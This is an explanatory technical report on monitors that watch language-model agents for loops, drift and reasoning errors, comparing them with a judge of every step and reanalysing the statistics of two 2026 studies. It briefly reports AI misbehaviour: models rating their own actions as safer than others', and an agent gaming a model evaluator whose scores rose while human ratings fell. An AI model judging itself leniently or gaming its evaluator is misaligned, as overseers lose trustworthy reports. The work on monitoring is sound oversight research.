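# Parallel monitors for language-model agents: what they watch, when they intervene, and what they cost compared with a judge of every step

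## What a parallel monitor is and how it differs from a judge

A parallel monitor is a separate process that checks a running language-model agent for signs of trouble and can intervene before the run ends. Papers also call it a companion, a critic or a supervisor. The usual alternative is a second language model that grades every step the agent takes, known as LLM-as-judge. The two overlap a good deal, and much of the disagreement over which is cheaper or better depends on what a given system does under either name.

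### Agents, steps and judges

A language model reads text and produces more text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. An agent is a language model that works on a task in repeated rounds, usually with tools. For example, to repair a failing test in some code, the model writes a little reasoning and picks an action, such as running a command or opening a file. The surrounding program carries out the action and adds the result to the text that the model reads next. One round of reasoning, action and result is a step, and the full record of the steps is the trajectory. If there are no tools, as in a mathematics problem, a step is one segment of the reasoning.

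A model's visible reasoning, or chain of thought, is the text it writes before it answers or acts. This text gives an observer more information than the actions alone, though it may leave out things that influenced the answer. A monitor can also read the model's hidden states, the vectors of numbers that its layers compute for each token, if the builder has access to them.

A judge is an additional call to a language model, which can be the agent's own model or a different one. The prompt contains the task, some of the recent steps and a question, such as whether the last step was correct and useful. The model replies with a score or a label. A judge of every step repeats this call after each step, so an agent that takes 40 steps needs 40 extra calls. Each call also has to reprocess enough of the trajectory to interpret the newest step.

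### What can go wrong in a run

*The Cognitive Companion* (Khan and Khan, 2026), a small feasibility study of one such monitor, defines four states an agent can be in. An agent is on track when each step adds new reasoning, evidence or conclusions. It is looping when it repeats earlier work without getting closer to the goal, and drifting when its steps become less and less relevant to the original task. It is stuck when it makes no real progress and its reasoning gets worse, with, for example, shorter replies or more expressions of uncertainty.

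These four states leave out an agent that makes a mistake and carries on smoothly. *Beyond Content Safety* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) covers this case. Its list of six unsafe reasoning behaviours includes loops and deviation from the goal, but also misread tasks, invalid inferences and calculation errors. It illustrates the list with a school problem in which Natalia sells 48 clips in April and half as many in May, for a total of 72. One faulty chain correctly calculates May's sales as 24, but then infers that the two-month total must also halve because sales halved in May, and gives 24 as the answer. The chain doesn't repeat itself or wander from the problem. This report calls this kind of failure confident error.

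Confident error is harder to detect than the other failures. A monitor can find a loop by comparing steps with one another, and drift by comparing them with the task. Neither check requires the right answer, but to catch the clip mistake the monitor has to follow the arithmetic.

A loop in a tool-using agent might look like this invented trajectory, in which the task is to fix a program that misreads dates:

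1. The agent runs the tests. One fails, because the program rejects "31/12/2025".
2. It opens the settings file and finds a line that puts the month first.
3. It reasons that the day should come first and changes the line.
4. It runs the tests. The same one fails.
5. It reasons that the change may not have been saved and writes the line again.
6. It runs the tests. The same one fails.
7. It reasons that the format may need stating in full and writes the line once more.
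8. It runs the tests. The same one fails.

The program never reads that settings file. Each edit comes with a new, plausible reason, so someone reading step 7 alone might well approve it, and would need to read steps 3 to 8 together to see the problem.

### How often agents loop

Builders are likely to come across a figure of 30%. Khan and Khan state that agents loop, drift or get stuck "at rates up to 30% on hard tasks", and that models with 1.5 billion parameters enter repetitive states on about 30% of challenging reasoning tasks. Their citation has a placeholder instead of the paper's identifying number, and its title and author list are wrong. They evidently mean *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (Pipis, Garg and colleagues, 2025), whose 30% figure applies much more narrowly than their claim.

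Pipis and colleagues tested nine open reasoning models, without tools, on the 60 problems from the 2024 and 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a high-school contest. They varied the temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into the choice of each token. At temperature zero, known as greedy decoding, the model always picks the most probable token. They counted a response as looping if the same run of 30 consecutive units of text appeared in it at least 20 times.

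The 30% looping rate is for one model, OpenThinker3-1.5B, under greedy decoding and averaged over all the problems. It looped in 51% of responses on the 20 hardest problems and 13% on the 20 easiest. QwQ-32B, the larger model whose output it was trained on, looped in 4%. Another small model, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1, looped in 76%, and the 32-billion-parameter version in 37%. Looping largely disappeared at higher temperatures, which most providers recommend for this reason.

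So "30% on hard tasks" is too low for that model on hard problems and far too high for a larger model at ordinary settings. It also doesn't cover drifting or getting stuck, which Pipis and colleagues did not measure. They counted only verbatim repetition, which misses some loops. In one trace they describe, the model repeatedly derived the same fact in different words before it began repeating one sentence. Their results don't give a looping rate for agents that use tools, and a builder who needs one would do better to count loops in their own agent's logs.

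The study's explanation of why loops happen is more useful. Suppose that at some point in the training examples the right move is to go forward with probability 0.7 and back with probability 0.3. A model that has learned this properly will go forward. But if it can't distinguish the correct way forward from four others, it spreads the 0.7 over all five, giving each 0.14. Going back, still at 0.3, is then the most probable move, so under greedy decoding the model goes back every time. In general, if the easy backward move has probability *p* and there are *n* indistinguishable ways forward, the model loops whenever *p* is greater than (1 − *p*)/*n*. Pipis and colleagues reproduced the effect in small models trained on an artificial path-finding task. They also observed in real traces that the longer a model repeats itself, the more confident it becomes in the next repetition, which is a reason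 to catch loops early.

Raising the temperature helps the model out of the loop but does not correct the faulty probabilities. The small OpenThinker models still wrote much longer answers than their teacher at high temperature.

### The cheap defences

Most agent frameworks already include some protection against runaway agents, with almost no overhead, so a monitor is worth running only if it adds to that protection.

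The crudest protection is a step limit. LangGraph, LangChain's widely used framework for building agents, counts super-steps, which are rounds in which every component that is ready runs at the same time. In the JavaScript version, a run ends with an error after 25 super-steps by default, according to LangChain's *Graph API overview*. LangChain's *GRAPH_RECURSION_LIMIT*, the page on the matching error in the Python version, warns that a complex workflow may reach the limit without looping, and gives an example that raises it to 1,000. LangChain also offers an optional cap on the number of model calls.

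A limit of this kind doesn't measure progress. A limit of 25 cuts off a long run that is going well, while one of 1,000 lets a loop that began at step 3 continue for hundreds of steps. Stopping can also throw away work. nirgi, a developer on LangChain's forum, asked in *What does recursionLimit actually count in createAgent?* how to stop an agent just short of the limit, because as far as they could tell the error discards the partial answer.

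Repetition penalties act earlier, as the model chooses its next token, by lowering the probability of tokens that have already appeared. Pipis and colleagues switched them off, so their rates show how often models loop without them. Khan and Khan object that such a penalty discourages repeated words but not repeated ideas, as in the invented trajectory, where the agent phrased each attempt differently. Penalties are also a problem in programming, because correct code has to repeat the same names.

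Rule-based stuck detectors come closest to a real monitor. OpenHands, an open-source platform for software-writing agents, has one that is on by default and can halt the run. The documentation page OpenHands' *Agent Stuck Detector* lists five patterns:

- the same action with the same result, four or more times
- the same action ending in an error, three or more times
- three or more messages in a row from the agent without user input or meaningful progress
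- two action-and-result pairs that alternate for six or more cycles
- repeated errors from an overfull context window, the stretch of text a model can take in at once

The detector ignores superficial differences such as timestamps, but it compares actions by their tool, their content and the thought that came with them. It would probably miss the invented trajectory. Steps 3 to 8 contain only three cycles of editing and testing, and the edits would seem to count as different actions because each is given a new reason.

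OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models, has a similar feature that is off by default, according to *Doom-Loop Detection*. It treats two tool calls as the same when all their inputs match, unless the developer defines sameness differently. When it detects a loop, it can hand the next turn to a stronger model and then switch back to the cheaper one.

Rules like these ought to catch most exact loops, and a builder should probably turn them on before considering anything else. A more expensive monitor would have to catch drift, confident errors, and loops whose wording varies.

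### Four choices, and where monitor and judge overlap

Monitors differ in what they read and when they check. A monitor may read only the agent's actions and their results, or it may also read the visible reasoning or the model's hidden states. In practice, reading hidden states means that the builder has to run the model rather than use an API that returns only text. A monitor may check after every step, after every few steps, or only when triggered by a signal that takes little compute to produce.

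Another choice is whether the agent waits for the monitor's verdict. If it waits, every check lengthens the run, but a warning arrives before the next action. If it carries on, the check may add no waiting time, but the alarm may come after the agent has done something harmful, such as deleting a file. The last choice is what the monitor may do when it raises an alarm. It could add a hint to the agent's context, undo an action, halt the run, or call a person.

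A parallel monitor is a way of placing a detector alongside the agent. A judge is one kind of detector, a language model asked for an opinion, so a parallel monitor can use a judge. Khan and Khan built two versions of their monitor. One uses a judge after every second step, prompting the same model that runs the agent with the three most recent steps and asking for a status, a one-sentence reason and, if needed, some guidance. The other replaces this extra call with a probe, a small classifier trained on the agent's hidden states.

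The Reasoning Safety Monitor that Wang and colleagues propose is even more clearly both a parallel monitor and a judge of every step. It is an off-the-shelf language model with a long prompt describing the six unsafe behaviours. It runs in parallel with the model it watches, inspects each reasoning step as it appears, and interrupts at the first unsafe one. So when a paper reports that a parallel monitor beats a judge, it matters which of the four choices changed between the two.

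### Reading a detector's score

Most detectors give each case a suspicion score and raise an alarm when the score passes a threshold. A common measure of such a detector is its AUROC, the chance that it scores a random bad case above a random good one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.0. The false alarm rate is the share of good cases that the detector flags.

Suppose a monitor gives three looping trajectories scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and five healthy ones scores of 0.6, 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The looping trajectory has the higher score in 13 of the 15 possible pairs of one looping and one healthy trajectory, so the AUROC is 13/15, or about 0.87. With the threshold at 0.55, the monitor catches two of the three looping trajectories and flags one of the five healthy ones, a false alarm rate of 20%. Lowering the threshold to 0.35 catches all three looping trajectories but doubles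 the false alarm rate to 40%. The AUROC is the same at both thresholds, so a builder cannot work out from it alone how often a monitor will interrupt good work.

False alarms matter more when the failure is rare. If the monitor with the 0.55 threshold watches 1,000 runs and 30% of them loop, it raises 200 correct alarms and 140 false ones. If 4% loop, as with QwQ-32B under greedy decoding, it raises about 27 correct alarms and 192 false ones, so about seven in eight alarms interrupt an agent that was not looping.

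Whether a rate is per check or per trajectory matters just as much. If a monitor wrongly flags 5% of healthy checks and its errors are independent, it will flag 40% of healthy trajectories at least once over 10 checks, and 64% over 20. Real errors tend to cluster in the same odd-looking runs, so the true figures would be lower, but still above 5%. Wang and colleagues report their rate per chain, which is more demanding. Their monitor let about 98% of valid reasoning chains finish without interruption, a false alarm rate of around 2%. For a chain of 20 steps with independent errors, that means a false alarm on only about one healthy step in a thousand.

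## The Cognitive Companion: one monitor built two ways

Khan and Khan published their monitor in April 2026. It is one design with two interchangeable detectors, a language model and a probe, and they ran both on the same agent and tasks. In the abstract, they report that the language model cut repetition by 52–62%, and that the probe had a mean effect of +0.471 and a best AUROC of 0.840. All of these numbers come from very small experiments. They acknowledge this and call the work a feasibility study, but their own tables don't support some of their conclusions.

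### The design

The system has an agent that works on the task step by step, an observer that checks whether the agent is still on track, and an intervention handler that determines how to respond to the observer's verdict. A builder can swap the observer without changing the other two parts, as Khan and Khan did.

The handler has three modes. It can silently give the agent a hint, alert a person, or reframe the task for the agent directly. A false alarm does little harm if the agent gets a hint it can ignore, and more if the handler reframes a task that the agent was halfway through and handling properly.

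Khan and Khan describe the goal as minimising a loss, a single number that weighs three kinds of harm. In outline:

loss = *a* × missed alarms + *b* × false alarms + *c* × overhead

The weights depend on the job. An agent that can delete files needs a large *a*, and one that a customer is waiting for needs a large *c*. The formula is a sensible way to compare monitors, but the experiments measure only its last term. Khan and Khan measured an overhead of about 11% of running time for the language model and none for the probe. They don't report rates of missed alarms or false alarms for either.

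### The language-model version

Here the observer is the agent's own model, which reads the last three steps after every second step. It must reply in three fixed fields (STATUS, REASON and GUIDANCE), which keeps the reply short and lets an ordinary program read it.

A three-step window is so narrow that a loop could pass for ordinary debugging. In the invented date-format trajectory, each cycle of the loop takes two steps, an edit and a test. A check after step 8 would cover only a failed test in step 6, an edit with a plausible reason in step 7, and the same failed test again in step 8.

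A model may also judge its own work too leniently. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, tested ten models for this by holding the action fixed and changing how the prompt presented it. The models rated an action as safer or more correct when it appeared as their own earlier turn than when a user pasted it into a new conversation. In a test on software patches, the AUROC for telling working patches from broken ones was 0.99 in a new conversation, 0.92 when the patch was in the model's previous turn, and 0.89 when the model wrote and rated the patch in the same turn. Telling the model that it had written the patch did not by itself cause the bias.

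So it is safer to run the monitor as a separate call with the recent steps pasted in, which is how Khan and Khan's observer seems to work. If a builder instead appends "are you stuck?" to the agent's own conversation, the monitor will probably be more lenient. But a fresh prompt won't help the model catch mistakes that it would miss in anyone's work.

### The probe version

The probe version makes no extra call. The program averages the agent's hidden states from layer 28 over the last 10 tokens of a step and passes the resulting vector to a logistic regression. This simple classifier multiplies each number in the vector by a learned weight, adds up the products and converts the total into a probability that the agent is "degraded". The program checks after every second step and intervenes if the probability is above 0.55.

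The agent was Gemma 4 E4B, a small open model that Google DeepMind built to run on devices such as phones and laptops. According to its model card, it has 42 layers, so layer 28 is two thirds of the way through. The card also gives it 4.5 billion effective parameters, a count that excludes some large lookup tables. It scores 42.2% on Tau2, a test of tool-using agents, while the largest Gemma 4 model scores 76.9%. A monitor that helps such a weak agent may not help a stronger one, which makes different mistakes and may follow advice better.

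The probe's "degraded" label covers looping, drifting and being stuck without distinguishing between them, and the probe gives no reason or guidance. This makes it harder for the intervention handler to choose the right response, because a looping agent needs to try something new while a drifting agent needs to return to the task it was given.

To train the probe, Khan and Khan ran the language-model version after every step, for eight steps per task, and used its STATUS replies as the labels. The probe therefore learned to predict what the language-model version would reply.

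### The experiments

The agent had no tools and reasoned in text about six tasks, which Khan and Khan sorted by the failure they expected. They expected loops on the Liar Paradox ("this sentence is false") and the Ship of Theseus (whether a ship is still the same ship after every plank is replaced). They expected drift on an essay-like question about consciousness and on designing a startup. The other two, choosing a database and designing an algorithm, were structured tasks with a definite deliverable and a natural stopping point.

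Nobody checked the answers, and in the two experiments with Gemma, the model itself scored each step from 0 to 10 for relevance, progress and coherence. In the language-model version, the same model also writes the guidance, so the agent may learn to produce what the model scores highly. That would bias a comparison between runs, whereas equal generosity to all runs wouldn't matter much. *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (2024) documents this happening when a model revised its essays against a model evaluator. The evaluator's scores rose while human readers' scores fell.

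Repetition has a more objective measure, Jaccard similarity, which is the number of distinct words that two consecutive steps share divided by the number of distinct words in the two together. "The sentence is true" and "the sentence is false" share three words out of five, a similarity of 0.6. These sentences contradict each other, so the measure can overstate repeated meaning, although Khan and Khan consider it a conservative lower bound. Similarity can also fall simply because a hint introduced a new topic.

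The initial experiment tested the language-model version only on the Liar Paradox. The monitor intervened once, after step 2. Mean repetition was 0.367 without the monitor and 0.176 with it, a drop of 52%, and the mean quality score rose from 8.8 to 9.3. The agent's replies became shorter from step to step without the monitor but stayed about the same length with it. The 52–62% reduction that the abstract reports on "loop-prone tasks" seems to come from the two sessions of this experiment, and so from a single task. The agent completed that task with or without the monitor, so there was no failure to prevent.

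The main experiment compared three conditions on six tasks: no monitor, the language-model version and the probe version. Each condition had three runs per task, for a total of 54 runs of six steps each. Khan and Khan report the results as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two means divided by the standard deviation of the runs. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

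| Task | Type | Language model, *d* | Probe, *d* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liar Paradox | Loop-prone | +0.71 | +2.04 |
| Ship of Theseus | Loop-prone | −0.82 | −0.82 |
| Consciousness | Drift-prone | +0.43 | +0.87 |
| Startup design | Drift-prone | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Database decision | Structured | −0.82 | 0.00 |
| Algorithm design | Structured | +0.77 | +0.73 |
| Mean of the six | | +0.047 | +0.471 |

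The language-model version made almost no difference to quality on average. It didn't reduce repetition either, with a mean effect of +0.014, where a negative number would mean less repetition. The drop of more than half in the initial experiment did not carry over to the wider set of tasks. The probe version did reduce repetition, with a mean effect of −0.646.

The last experiment tested the monitor on two smaller models, Qwen 2.5 1.5B and Llama 3.2 1B, with three tasks each. The monitor intervened about once per run, but quality did not improve in any of the six cases. Khan and Khan suggest that models of this size may be unable to act on guidance.

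That's plausible, but the quality measure was too crude to show it. It depended mainly on response length and some basic signs of completeness, and its average change was 0.000 for both models. Llama's text did change, because its repetition score fell by 0.121 over the same runs. The quality score may already have been at its ceiling.

### The claim about task types

Khan and Khan's main practical conclusion is that the benefit depends on the type of task. They suggest turning the monitor on for loop-prone and drift-prone tasks and leaving it off for structured ones, where they say it "causes harm". The support for this is a summary table with a mean effect for each type. Since each type has only two tasks, anyone can recompute those means from the per-task results:

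| Type | Language model, published | Language model, recomputed | Probe, published | Probe, recomputed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loop-prone | +0.37 | −0.06 | +0.61 | +0.61 |
| Drift-prone | +0.22 | +0.22 | +0.44 | +0.44 |
| Structured | −0.29 | −0.03 | 0.00 | +0.37 |

Three of the six published type means disagree with the per-task results, and the overall means suggest that the error is in the type means. Each type has two tasks, so the three type means for each monitor should average to its overall mean. The published type means average to +0.10 for the language model and +0.35 for the probe, but the reported overall means are +0.047 and +0.471. The type means recomputed from the per-task results match both overall means, apart from rounding.

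The correction removes most of the pattern. The probe's mean effect ranges only from +0.37 to +0.61 across the three types, while its effects on the two loop-prone tasks differ by almost 3. The probe did no measurable harm on either structured task. Its only negative result was on the Ship of Theseus, where Khan and Khan's rule would turn it on. Monitors may still help more on some kinds of work than on others, but this experiment is not evidence for it.

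### How much of it is noise

Khan and Khan did no significance tests, which they list as a limitation. A rough calculation from their results, treating the six tasks as a sample of possible tasks, gives a 95% interval of about −0.6 to +1.5 for the probe's mean effect and −0.7 to +0.8 for the language model's. The probe beat the language model by 0.43 on average, with an interval from −0.2 to +1.0. So the data are compatible with a large benefit from the probe, no benefit, or some harm. Without the Liar Paradox task, the probe's mean effect falls from +0.47 to +0.16.

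The individual effects are even less reliable. With three runs on each side, the standard error of *d* is about 0.8 even if the monitor has no effect. Every value in the per-task table except the probe's +2.04 is within about one standard error of zero.

The value −0.82 also appears three times in the table. The formula gives this value whenever five of the six runs get the same score and the sixth differs in the baseline's favour, by any amount. Suppose the unmonitored runs score 9, 9 and 9, and the monitored ones 9, 9 and 8.9. The means differ by 0.033 and the pooled standard deviation is 0.041, so *d* is −0.82, by convention a large effect. Only the individual scores could confirm that this happened, but the −0.82 in the table may not reflect a noticeable drop in quality.

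Khan and Khan's own "presence effect" suggests the same thing. In several experiments the monitor never intervened, yet quality scores matched or exceeded the baseline's. They offer three hypotheses: bias in the model's scoring of itself, random variation between runs, and some kind of priming of the agent when the monitor starts up.

Priming is an unlikely explanation. A probe only reads numbers that the model has already computed, and the language-model observer runs in a separate call. Unless something leaks from the monitor to the agent, an agent whose monitor never intervenes gets exactly the same input as an agent with no monitor. Its runs are then extra baseline runs, which will differ from one another by chance at the temperature of 1.0 that Khan and Khan used.

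The presence effect is therefore best read as a measurement of noise, which is useful as a baseline. If silent monitors can appear to improve quality, an active monitor has to show a larger improvement before its interventions can be credited. A builder can measure this baseline by running some tasks with the monitor on and its interventions switched off.

### The AUROC of 0.840

The probe's best AUROC, 0.840, comes from 35 labelled steps, 10 degraded and 25 on track. This is equivalent to correctly ranking 210 of the 250 possible pairs of one degraded and one on-track step. Khan and Khan used cross-validation, which trains the probe on part of the data, tests it on the rest, and rotates until every step has been tested.

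The probe scored a perfect 1.000 on its training examples at all four layers tested. This score means little, because a hidden-state vector contains far more numbers than there were examples, which lets a classifier separate almost any set of labels.

The usual formula for AUROC uncertainty gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.67 to 1. Varoquaux (2017), in *Cross-validation failure*, found error bars of about ±10% with 100 samples in brain-imaging studies, which also fit classifiers to many measurements of few cases. He warned that the spread between rounds of cross-validation badly understates this error. If the error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, it would be about ±17% with 35 samples.

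The true figure is probably lower than 0.840 for two other reasons. First, Khan and Khan picked the best of four layers using the same 35 examples, and the other three scored between 0.720 and 0.780. Second, at eight steps per task, 35 examples amount to only about five runs. Neighbouring steps in a run resemble each other, so unless the cross-validation kept each run's steps in the same fold, the probe was partly tested on near-copies of its training data.

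The AUROC of 0.840 comes from an early round of data collection. Khan and Khan disclose that the round for the six-task experiment produced 32 labelled steps, of which only 3 were degraded, too few to compute a cross-validated AUROC. The probe that intervened, with a mean effect of +0.471, therefore appears to be a different probe from the one that scored 0.840, and its accuracy appears to be unknown. Khan and Khan also acknowledge that they trained it on tasks from the same set they tested it on, so even a good result would not show that it works on new tasks.

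### What a judge's labels can and cannot show

More data would narrow these intervals, but it wouldn't correct errors in the labels, which are the language-model version's replies. The probe's AUROC measures how well it predicts those replies. If the language-model version calls a healthy step degraded, the probe lowers its AUROC by ranking that step as healthy. An AUROC of 1.0 would mean that the probe ranked every step labelled degraded above every step labelled healthy, even where the labels were wrong.

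A good copy of the judge reduces the overhead in Khan and Khan's loss and leaves missed alarms and false alarms roughly where they were. This is useful because a monitor that adds no overhead can check more often. But it is evidence of lower overhead, and a claim of better detection needs labels from a source other than the judge.

A formula from *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) makes the limit precise. The paper is about a small model that learns to copy a large judge's verdicts on whether an answer matches a reference answer. Let *A* be the copy's accuracy against the judge's labels, and *ρ* the share of cases where the judge agrees with people. With two possible labels, the copy can be right in two ways. It can match the judge when the judge is right, or differ from the judge when the judge is wrong. If its departures from the judge have nothing to do with whether the judge is right, its accuracy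 against human labels is

*Aρ* + (1 − *A*)(1 − *ρ*)

Suppose the judge is right on 80% of steps, and a probe matches it 85% of the time whether the judge is right or wrong. The probe is then right on 71% of steps, made up of 68% where it matches a correct judgment and 3% where it differs from a wrong one. A probe that always matched the judge would be right on 80%.

The assumption of independence may fail, and the probe's accuracy could then be anywhere from 65% to 95%. It is 95%, clearly better than the judge's, if the probe departs from the judge only on steps where the judge is wrong, and 65% if it departs only where the judge is right. The probe could therefore be better or worse than the judge, and it can be better because a simple classifier sometimes smooths out random errors in the labels it learns from. The agreement rate is 85% in every case, so a builder cannot use it to tell how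 accurate the probe is.

How much this matters depends on how accurate the judge is. In *BERT-as-a-Judge*, the judge and human annotators agreed on 97.5% of 3,212 examples, so copying the judge loses very little accuracy. But that judge compared answers with a reference, which is much easier than deciding whether an essay about consciousness has begun to drift. Khan and Khan did not compare their judge's labels with a person's or another model's.

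The strength of the judge matters too. Khan and Khan draw on a framework called INSPECTOR, but they cite it with a placeholder number and the wrong authors. *Rethinking LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the actual source, proposes that evaluating a text takes much less capacity than writing one, so a small model's hidden states may contain a good assessment even when its written verdict is poor.

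To test this, they had DeepSeek-V3, a large model, score answers to mathematics and science questions, then trained probes on models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters to predict those scores. When the probes only had to separate good answers from bad, they reached about 80–90% on F1, a measure that accounts for both missed cases and false alarms. On most tasks, the probes beat the same small models' written verdicts by more than 20 points.

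Li and colleagues also treated the judge's scores as the truth, so their results show that a small model can imitate a large one well. This is more useful than Khan and Khan's probe, which imitates the model it sits in. In one test that depended less on the judge, Li and colleagues used the probes to choose training examples for another model. That model learned about as well from these as from examples DeepSeek-V3 had chosen, and better than from random ones.

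Probes can do better than a judge when they are trained on human labels. Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*, had two 27-billion-parameter models grade news summaries, and trained probes on the models' internal activity to predict human experts' ratings. They measured agreement with the experts on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. On coherence, Gemma 3's own scores reached 0.50 and the probe reached 0.68. The probe did better in most comparisons, but on factual consistency Gemma's own scores were better, at 0.64 against 0.56.

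The largest gain was on fluency, where Gemma's agreement with the experts was −0.42 and the probe's was 0.56. Part of that gain may be an artefact, because the prompt told the judge to look for formatting problems and all the summaries were in lower case. The probe could learn from the ratings that the experts didn't mind the lower case.

*Opening LLM Judges* (2026) reports a similar result for judges that choose between two answers. On 590 test items, a 24-billion-parameter judge agreed with people 70.0% of the time, while a probe on the same judge, trained on 3,349 human labels, agreed 75.3% of the time. Retraining the whole judge on the same labels lowered its agreement to 65.9%. Neither study is about agents, but both use a standard that is independent of the judge, which Khan and Khan's study lacks.

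Human labels are expensive, and Khan and Khan aim for at least 200 examples of each class in a follow-up. Where a task has a checkable answer, outcomes can replace human labels. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) trains probes on whether the final answer was correct, and also on rollout rates. To get a rollout rate, one stops the model partway through a problem, lets it continue many times from that point, and counts how often it reaches the right answer. If 8 of 10 continuations succeed before a step and only 1 of 10 after it, that step probably caused the failure, regardless of how a judge rates it. The continuations take a lot of compute, but only while the builder is collecting labels. The method would work for a coding agent with a good set of tests, but it can't label a run on the Liar Paradox, which has no right answer.

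## Using a second language model to detect trouble

Wang and colleagues' Reasoning Safety Monitor, first posted in March 2026 and since revised, has a much more detailed prompt than Khan and Khan's observer. Three people marked the mistakes it had to find, so its scores don't depend on another model's judgments, unlike those of Khan and Khan's probe. But the monitor reads chains of reasoning, and Wang and colleagues did not test it on agents that use tools.

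### Building the monitor

A program has to cut the model's output into steps before the monitor can check it. Wang and colleagues cut at each blank line, or after 512 tokens if none comes first. The token limit matters most for loops, since a model that repeats one phrase may never write another blank line. For a tool-using agent, a more natural boundary is the end of each round of reasoning, action and result. But a monitor that has to block harmful actions must check each one before the tool runs.

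The builder then chooses how much history to pass to the monitor. Wang and colleagues pass the original problem and every step so far. The monitor can then compare the newest step with any earlier one, which it could not do with a three-step window. However, the total amount it reads grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. A compromise, which they did not test, is to pass the task and the last few steps in full, plus one line for each older step with its action and result. In the invented date-format trajectory, those lines would show the same edit and the same failed test three times. The loop is easier to see there than in the full text, where each edit comes with a new argument.

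The prompt lists six types of error. In the table below, the middle column follows the paper's examples, which all use a word problem in which Natalia sells 48 clips in April and half as many in May. The examples in the last column are invented, and they apply the same errors to the date-format task.

| Type | In the clip problem | In a coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Misinterpretation | Takes "half as many" to mean twice as many and answers 144 | Changes how the program displays dates, when the fault is in how it reads them |
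| Logical fallacy | Halves the two-month total because May's sales halved | Concludes from a failed test that the file did not save |
| Calculation error | Adds 48 and 24 to get 62 | Converts a timestamp to the wrong day |
| Reasoning loop | Keeps rechecking that 24 × 2 = 48 | Rewrites the same setting after each failed test |
| Goal deviation | Moves on to the history of the paper clip | Starts tidying unrelated code |
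| Premature conclusion | Answers 96 with no working | Reports the fault as fixed without running the tests |

For each step, the monitor must return five fields in JSON, a format that ordinary programs can read: whether there is an error, its type, a confidence between 0 and 1, a direct quotation of the faulty text, and an explanation of at most 50 words. After step 7 of the date-format trajectory, a good verdict might be:

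```
{
  "error_detected": true,
  "error_type": "4. Reasoning Loop",
  "confidence": 0.85,
  "error_location": "writes the line once more",
  "error_explanation": "Third edit of the same setting. The same test
    failed after the first two. Nothing shows the program reads this file."
}
```

The quotation is useful because a program can search the step for it and discard the verdict if it isn't there. The confidence is less useful than it looks because, in the design that Wang and colleagues describe, any positive verdict halts the model. Their results therefore don't show whether a verdict at 0.9 is more reliable than one at 0.6, and a builder who wants to set a threshold has to test that on their own runs. The order of the fields may also matter. A language model generates text from left to right, so a monitor that doesn't reason first outputs true or false before any explanation. Moving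 the explanation to the top is easy to try.

Two of the prompt's rules are meant to prevent false alarms. One requires the monitor to judge only the current step, so that it doesn't report an old error again at every later check. As a result, if the monitor misses a mistake at step 5, it doesn't reconsider it later, even if step 9 makes the mistake obvious.

The other rule tells the monitor not to flag guesses and questions, such as "Maybe X is true". Models that reason at length try out many ideas they later drop, and a monitor that objected to each wrong guess would interrupt constantly. For an agent that acts, the exemption should cover only what the agent writes, not what it does. The monitor should ignore the thought "Maybe nobody needs the old backups" but still be able to flag the agent for deleting them.

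### How well it finds the first bad step

To test the monitor, Wang and colleagues collected 2,429 faulty chains of reasoning. Three doctoral students marked the first bad step in each chain and its type. They agreed closely, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.89 for the position and 0.86 for the type, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. None of them used the "other" option for the type.

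Only 1,069 of these chains contain mistakes that models made unprompted. The other 1,360 come from four kinds of deliberate attack on the model's reasoning. Attacks make up an even larger share of the test set, which has 100 chains from each of six sources, four of them attacks. The headline accuracy is therefore measured on a set in which two thirds of the chains were deliberately corrupted.

The score is the share of chains in which the monitor picks out exactly the first bad step, so an alarm one step early or late counts as a failure. The table compares the monitor, running on Google's Gemini-3-Flash, with three other detectors. Qwen2.5-PRM is a process reward model, a model trained to score each step of a solution, in this case in mathematics. LLM-as-Critic prompts GPT-4o to look for factual errors, and SelfCheck has GPT-4o redo each step and compares the two versions. The last two columns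 give the false alarm rate per chain on two collections of correct reasoning, ProcessBench (mathematics solutions) and BIG-Bench Mistake (reasoning puzzles).

| Detector | First bad step found | False alarms, ProcessBench | False alarms, BIG-Bench Mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning Safety Monitor | 92.00% | 2.07% | 5.75% |
| Qwen2.5-PRM | 74.33% | 3.63% | 41.09% |
| LLM-as-Critic | 53.50% | 84.46% | 90.52% |
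| SelfCheck | 33.11% | 59.07% | 53.45% |

LLM-as-Critic is also a language model with a prompt, and it flagged about nine in ten correct chains. Its four-sentence prompt describes the model as a "strict fact-checking expert" and asks whether a question and its answer contain factual errors, but in this test the answer was often an unfinished chain. GPT-4o is also an older model than Gemini-3-Flash, so the prompt can't explain all of the false alarms. Still, when a paper reports that its monitor beats an LLM judge, the judge's prompt is the first thing to check.

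The monitor's false alarm rates are based on few cases. The published percentages fit 4 false alarms among 193 chains for ProcessBench and 20 among 348 for BIG-Bench Mistake, which gives 95% intervals of roughly 1–5% and 4–9%. These rates are still far lower than those of the alternatives. If one chain in ten goes wrong and the monitor catches 92% of the faulty ones, 1,000 chains would produce about 92 correct alarms, along with 19 false alarms at the ProcessBench rate or 52 at the BIG-Bench Mistake rate.

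It may not catch that many errors when nobody is attacking the model. The paper reports accuracy by type of error, from 77% for logical fallacies to 97% for loops and goal deviation. Wang and colleagues plausibly attribute the 77% to the difficulty of spotting an argument that is coherent but invalid. But the figures look mislabelled and are probably accuracies by source. The six average exactly 92%, which would follow if there were equally many errors of each type. Wang and colleagues instead drew equal numbers from each source, and the types are spread very unevenly across the sources.

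If the table's columns follow the order in which the paper lists its sources, accuracy is 92% and 77% on the two sets of natural mistakes, and between 94% and 97% on the four attack sets. The average would then be about 85% for natural mistakes and 96% for attacks. The column order is a guess, which the released data could confirm or refute. For a builder whose agent simply makes mistakes, 85% is the safer figure to plan with.

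### What naming the errors does

Wang and colleagues also ran a shorter prompt that leaves out the six types and asks only whether the fragment contains "any errors". The effect depended heavily on the model that did the monitoring:

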